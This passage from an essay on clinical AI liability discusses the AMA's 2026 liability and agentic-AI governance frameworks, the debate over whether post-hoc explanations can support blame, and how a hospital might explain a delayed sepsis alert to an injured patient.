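On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. It assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that use the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association objects to treating doctors as the safeguard against harmful AI, because others control much of how it is built and used. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets suppliers' indemnification clauses. Such a clause might require a hospital to cover the supplier's losses if a patient sues, even where the supplier was at fault.

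On 13 October, the AMA published a separate, non-binding governance framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Applied to the 02:10 alert, these criteria suggest that the records company and the hospital were accountable, because they controlled the feed and could have fitted an alarm. The doctor had no control over the feed, but he had authority over the patient's treatment and knew the lactate from 01:35.

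The criteria are sensible, but they need a kind of reconstruction that many hospitals cannot yet do. The AMA also represents doctors, who would benefit from moving liability elsewhere. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November, adopting a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians who decline to use AI or to follow it, and of placing liability for defective products on those who make or sell them. Protection for declining advice makes sense when most alerts are false, but a law drafted too broadly could also protect a doctor who ignored 40 true sepsis alerts without looking at them.

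An earlier AMA policy calls for explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. Hearing Review reports that the policy also calls for independent parties, rather than developers, to judge whether a tool is explainable. Independent assessment would also help with liability, because a doctor cannot reasonably be expected to detect an unfaithful explanation at the bedside.

### Can post-hoc explanations support blame?

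Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that post-hoc explanations cannot support moral or legal judgements such as blame. They reason that to blame someone for a decision, we need the actual reasons for it, which a post-hoc explanation does not supply. They call these methods "insincere-by-design" and would rather have lawmakers face the trade-offs of readable models, including a possible loss of accuracy.

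The usual reply is that the reasons people give are also reconstructions. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one on the far right. They said they had chosen for quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. A doctor who explains a missed diagnosis at an inquiry may be just as wrong about her own thinking, and we still hold her responsible.

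That reply shows that blame does not always need an accurate account of someone's thoughts. Negligence law depends very little on such an account, because the court compares what the doctor knew and did with what a competent doctor would have done. But the reply doesn't show that an attribution, the list of factors on a screen, can replace a doctor's testimony. Lawyers can cross-examine a doctor, compare her account with her notes and hold her to it. Nobody is bound by an attribution unless the supplier has promised that it is faithful.

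In the sepsis case, the people to judge are the doctor, the hospital's managers and the staff of the two companies, and no one needs to blame the model. A post-hoc explanation can be evidence about these people's conduct even if it misdescribes the model. If the screen showed age as the main reason for an alert when the lactate level had determined it, the doctor may be less to blame for discounting the alert, and the supplier more to blame for displaying that reason without testing it.

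Babic and Cohen are right that an attribution should not replace the reason a patient was harmed, but their conclusion is too broad if it covers every explanation produced after the event. A rerun weeks later showed that the model scores 38% with the lactate result and 12% without it. That explanation is true of the model, and it helps to establish that the stalled feed delayed the alert. Their demand for actual reasons is strongest in triage, because the person who waited has a complaint about the rule itself, and a plausible substitute for the rule would mislead her.

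### What an injured patient can be told

The hospital could tell the woman something like this: "Our sepsis warning system received your blood result 49 minutes late because a computer connection had stalled. If the result had arrived on time, the system would probably have warned your doctor at about 01:25. He saw the result himself at 01:35 and ordered antibiotics at 02:25. We do not know whether earlier treatment would have prevented your complications."

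Evidence from the reconstruction supports each of these statements, and the uncertain ones are marked. The patient will probably also want to know why the doctor waited 50 minutes after seeing the result, which only he can explain. A chart of Shapley values would not help her, and it might lead her to think that something in her body had delayed the warning, when the cause was a stalled connection.

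Patients' legal right to learn what went wrong varies by country. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires health providers to tell patients about certain serious safety incidents, give a truthful account and apologise. American patients have a federal right to most of their medical records, but these may not include a supplier's server logs, and federal law protects some internal safety reviews from disclosure. Patients may therefore need to sue to get evidence that an alert was late. A hospital can spare patients this by getting its technical partners to agree beforehand that it may share their findings with patients.

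The hospital should also contact the man who went home before his lactate result reached the software. It never issued an alert about him, so he has no reason to ask for an explanation of one.
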